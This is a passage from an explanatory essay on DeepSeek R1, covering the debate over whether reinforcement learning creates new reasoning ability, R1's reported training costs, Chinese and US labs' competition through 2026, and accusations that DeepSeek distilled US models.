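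I think this is the strongest evidence against the idea that RL creates new reasoning, but it has limits. For someone using a model, solving a problem reliably is a large improvement on solving it once in 128 attempts, especially if they can't recognise the correct attempt. The experiments also used public models of modest size, and one of the programming models had only 832 steps of RL, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL would take a model beyond what its base model can do.

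In *ProRL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers argued that reinforcement learning (RL) can give a model reasoning abilities it lacked before. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on maths, programming, logic puzzles and other tasks. They reported that it solved some problems the starting model failed however many attempts it had, and that it improved most in areas where the starting model had been weak. But the starting model had already learned from R1's outputs, so the experiment shows what long RL training can add to a reasoning model, not whether RL alone can produce one.

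The disagreement continued in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argued that RL with a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. A curriculum usually means moving from easier questions to harder ones. In principle, practice on the easier ones might let the model occasionally solve questions it had always got wrong, and RL could then build on those successes.

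### Three different claims

People often confuse three claims that need different evidence. One is that RL raises a model's accuracy, which nobody in this debate seriously disputes. On the hardest level of the MATH test, for example, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% during training.

The claim that RL brings out existing behaviour is also well supported. It fits both the aha phrases in V3-Base and the way RL works. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that if the correct answer is among a base model's top 15 guesses, training can make it the top guess. He doubts that the "thinking" text reveals how the model reached its answer, because RL also rewards the dead ends in a successful attempt.

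The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), takes a position between this claim and a stronger one. It keeps the aha moment and still describes the model as developing strategies autonomously. Its conclusion is more careful, saying that pre-trained models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning and that self-checking "seemed to emerge organically" during RL.

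Whether RL creates new ability is still open, partly because people mean different things by "new". If a base model would find a solution once in a million attempts, and RL makes it find that solution routinely, RL has added something useful even though the base model could already produce the solution. A fair test for R1-Zero would compare it with V3-Base over many attempts at recent, difficult questions. DeepSeek reports that R1 solves 90.0% of AIME 2024 within 64 attempts but gives no matching figure for V3-Base. R1-Zero and V3-Base are both public, so anyone with enough hardware could run the comparison.

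## What did DeepSeek's results mean for Chinese and US labs?

According to the machine-generated summary of the R1 episode, training R1 may have cost between $100,000 and $1 million. This was an estimate, as DeepSeek hadn't yet given a figure. In September 2025, alongside the *Nature* version of its paper, DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000, which is within that range.

DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. Creating the SFT examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total was about 147,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $2 each, assuming it had rented the chips.

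Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *What went into training DeepSeek R1* that R1-Zero's training cost about $1 million. It had to guess how many attempts the model made in each training step, and used 65,536, a number from DeepSeek's earlier work. The actual number was 512, so Epoch AI assumed about a hundred times too many attempts over the whole run. But each attempt cost roughly twenty times what it had assumed, so its estimate of the total cost was only about five times too high. Longer answers or idle chips could explain the higher cost per attempt.

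### What the $294,000 leaves out

The base model is the largest omitted cost for which a figure is known. Epoch AI calculated that pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.66 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million at the same rate, so the step from V3 to R1 added only about a twentieth to that cost. TinyZero also cost little, under $30, because it started from a model that Alibaba had already paid to train.

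DeepSeek also left out salaries, overheads and its experiments, including trials on a smaller model with about 30 billion parameters. *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*, a commentary from the weeks after the release, points out that DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster rather than on rented chips, and that the cluster cost far more to assemble than the $5.5 million people were quoting for the model.

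*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, examines DeepSeek's true costs. The Shanghai magazine Xinmin (2025) gives the firm's estimate as about $2.6 billion, including chips, servers and running costs, but adds that DeepSeek will keep using the hardware, so the money shouldn't all be counted as the cost of R1.

These figures differ by a factor of almost 9,000, and both could be right. A lab that already has V3, the chips and a working training method might repeat R1's training for around $300,000, but building a company that can find that method costs far more.

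DeepSeek's efficiency was still real. Xinmin puts the cost of R1, including its base model, at about $6 million, compared with $60 million for Meta's Llama 3.1. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had under-reported V3's cost, and noted that Meta's Llama 3 70B had used about twice as much computation as V3 and performed worse. Epoch attributed the difference mainly to better algorithms.

For US labs, the more immediate problem was probably R1's price. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI thought most of this difference came from OpenAI's profit margin, which a competitor with a similar model could force down.

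### What people expected in early 2025

The machine-made summary also lists DeepSeek's effect on the pursuit of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work), its similarities to and differences from OpenAI, and data labelling, but it is a poor guide to what Pan argued about any of them. Notes from the closed-door meeting of 26 January cover many of the same topics in more detail. They combine the participants' remarks without naming anyone, which may be why the notes are sometimes contradictory.

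Participants thought DeepSeek cared more about advancing AI than about making money, and described its founder, Liang Wenfeng, as more technical than OpenAI's Sam Altman. But they thought Chinese labs were still reproducing other people's ideas, such as o1's reasoning, and expected the next gap between labs to depend on who came up with the next idea as important as that one.

They had heard that Liang labelled some of the data himself, and they partly credited careful labelling for DeepSeek's efficiency. DeepSeek concluded that reasoning depends less on large-scale human annotation than on hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computation. This is a fair description of R1-Zero, but human annotators helped make R1 readable.

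The boldest technical claim at the meeting was that logical tasks might no longer need SFT. Of the English versions of the notes, ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: The View from China* (2025) has "inference tasks" and Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek* has "reasoning tasks", probably because the Chinese word 推理 can mean either "reasoning" or "inference" (running a trained model). "Reasoning" makes more sense here. R1-Zero supports the claim, since it nearly matched R1 on AIME without SFT. But the claim failed as a forecast of how companies would build products, because R1 itself went through two rounds of SFT. The meeting notes also call R1 "fundamentally SFT-trained".

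The participants' view of computing needs has held up better. They thought a follower needs about a tenth as much computation as a pioneer, because a pioneer has to train many unsuccessful models, while a follower knows roughly what to aim for. They therefore did not expect R1 to make future training cheaper. They estimated that DeepSeek had about 10,000 older A100 chips and perhaps 3,000 H800s, and thought it might do even better with 100,000 or more.

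Three days after the R1 episode, Zhang's next guest, the investor Zhu Xiaohu, predicted that open models would soon overtake closed ones. Yet in an earlier interview with Liang, available in English from MR Online, the interviewer describes Zhu as putting quick commercial returns ahead of basic research and dismissing AGI as impractical.

Some American investors made similar predictions. One at the venture firm NEA expected open-source projects to outpace OpenAI soon, and at lower cost, because more people would contribute to them (Fortune, 2025). Shixiang's guests were more cautious. They thought closed models would struggle if open ones could do 95% of the same work for much less, but they had not yet seen developers switch in large numbers. The leading closed models were better at following programming instructions, and Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet specifically to use tools.

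### The year after R1

OpenAI published its own review, "The DeepSeek moment at 1", in January 2026. The Star's *OpenAI expects another ‘seismic shock’ from China* (2026) takes its headline from OpenAI's warning that China might surprise the industry again. The full text, in NetEase's *OpenAI 内部报告* ("OpenAI internal report"), is less dramatic. OpenAI wrote that US models still led, especially in science and complex reasoning, and that China's progress in 2025 had been uneven because export controls limited its access to chips. It also acknowledged that China now had many models close to the frontier, often open and cheap.

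OpenAI is not a neutral judge of its competitors, but some of its evidence supports part of Zhu's prediction. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of weekly activity to a peak of nearly 30% in 2025. These figures don't measure share of the whole market, since most ChatGPT users don't use OpenRouter. According to NetEase's commentary, Claude models accounted for over 60% of programming use on OpenRouter, while more than half of the use of open models was for role-play.

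The Stanford AI Index figures that NetEase cites also make R1 look less like a turning point. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, before R1 came out, the gap between the best US and Chinese models fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on the MATH test. Some of the narrowing is probably because the tests had become too easy to separate the best models.

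The change in how Chinese companies competed may have been more lasting. In *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*, Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, writes that large technology firms took the lead after R1, start-ups followed quickly, and competition shifted from individual models to complete systems.

In April 2026, DeepSeek released V4, its first model with a new architecture since R1. Three fellows assessed it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). One of them, Chris McGuire, thought V4 was probably the best open model available, but only slightly ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM 5.1, and not competitive with the best US models. DeepSeek put V4 about three to six months behind the frontier, while McGuire cited estimates of about seven months.

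That is surprisingly close to what people thought in early 2025. The notes from Shixiang's meeting put the gap at three to nine months, and Epoch AI guessed about six. These estimates don't all measure the same thing (Epoch AI's was about software efficiency), and a six-month gap means more when models are improving faster. Still, there is little sign that Chinese labs either overtook their US rivals or fell far behind. Open models spread quickly, as Zhu predicted, but in December 2026 the best ones were still Chinese and still some months behind the best closed models.

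Michael Horowitz, another of the fellows, thinks ability is the wrong thing to focus on. DeepSeek priced V4 at a quarter or less of what its American competitors charged, and Chinese models already had more downloads on Hugging Face than American ones. A country choosing a model for its schools or government offices might reasonably prefer a cheap one it can run itself to one that scores a little higher.

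### The argument over distillation

Scientific American recounts press reports from January 2025 that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied this during peer review, telling the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, although the base model had picked up AI-written text from the web.

Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, couldn't be completely sure, but thought other labs' replications showed that DeepSeek's method probably worked well enough without copying.

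OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought, which would have been the most useful part to copy, and this also counts in DeepSeek's favour. DeepSeek could still have used o1's answers or reasoning summaries, but it hasn't published its training data, so outsiders can't check whether it did.

The accusations in 2026 were broader. The day before V4 came out, the White House accused Chinese groups of trying to extract the abilities of US models on an industrial scale. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had made similar accusations. Horowitz attributes more than 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million interactions with Claude to DeepSeek, though these totals may cover several Chinese companies. Jessica Brandt, the third of the Council on Foreign Relations fellows, adds that the State Department told its diplomats to raise the problem with their foreign counterparts.

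Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. DeepSeek's denial was about R1, so it doesn't address the accusations about V4. Evidence about V4 also wouldn't show that R1 copied o1.

### Chips, copying or better methods?

McGuire and OpenAI both think a shortage of computing power is holding Chinese labs back. OpenAI cites delayed training, outages and late releases. McGuire notes that DeepSeek admitted it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro, the larger version, to most customers. This admission is more convincing than either's general argument, because McGuire favours tighter export controls and OpenAI competes with DeepSeek. But it mainly shows that DeepSeek couldn't serve the model widely, rather than why the model was weaker.

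The chip explanation could still hold even though R1's main training runs needed only 512 chips, because those runs came after DeepSeek had trained a strong base model and abandoned several other approaches. If Shixiang's guests were right about pioneers and followers, a shortage of chips would mostly limit how many new ideas a lab could try.

Even the chip explanation depends on disputed facts. DeepSeek optimised V4 to run on Huawei's chips, but US officials say it trained the model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. If the officials are right, V4 is much better evidence of what a Chinese lab can do with restricted American hardware than of what it could do without it.

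It's harder to say how much distillation has helped. Brandt attributes V4's abilities partly to illicit access to American intellectual property. McGuire thinks distillation has saved DeepSeek hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in research costs, but gives no calculation. Tunstall, by contrast, thought DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without copying, though that judgment was about R1, not V4.

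DeepSeek showed that distillation can work when it trained smaller models on R1's outputs. But Shixiang's guests warned that distillation makes a model's answers less varied, and that no lab could surpass OpenAI by distillation alone.

Chinese labs also have good methods of their own. V4 can process a million tokens of text with a fraction of the computation V3 needed. McGuire, who is otherwise critical of DeepSeek, considers this a real engineering achievement and thinks Chinese labs are largely keeping pace with US ones in algorithmic efficiency.

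The evidence fits the explanation that good methods and some distillation keep Chinese labs close behind US labs, while a shortage of chips makes it hard for them to get ahead. It's hard to say how much each factor contributes, because all three affect the same labs. McGuire predicts that fully cutting off China's access to US chips, models and chipmaking tools would extend the US lead from months to years. Brandt puts more emphasis on distillation and suggests sanctions against the companies that do it.
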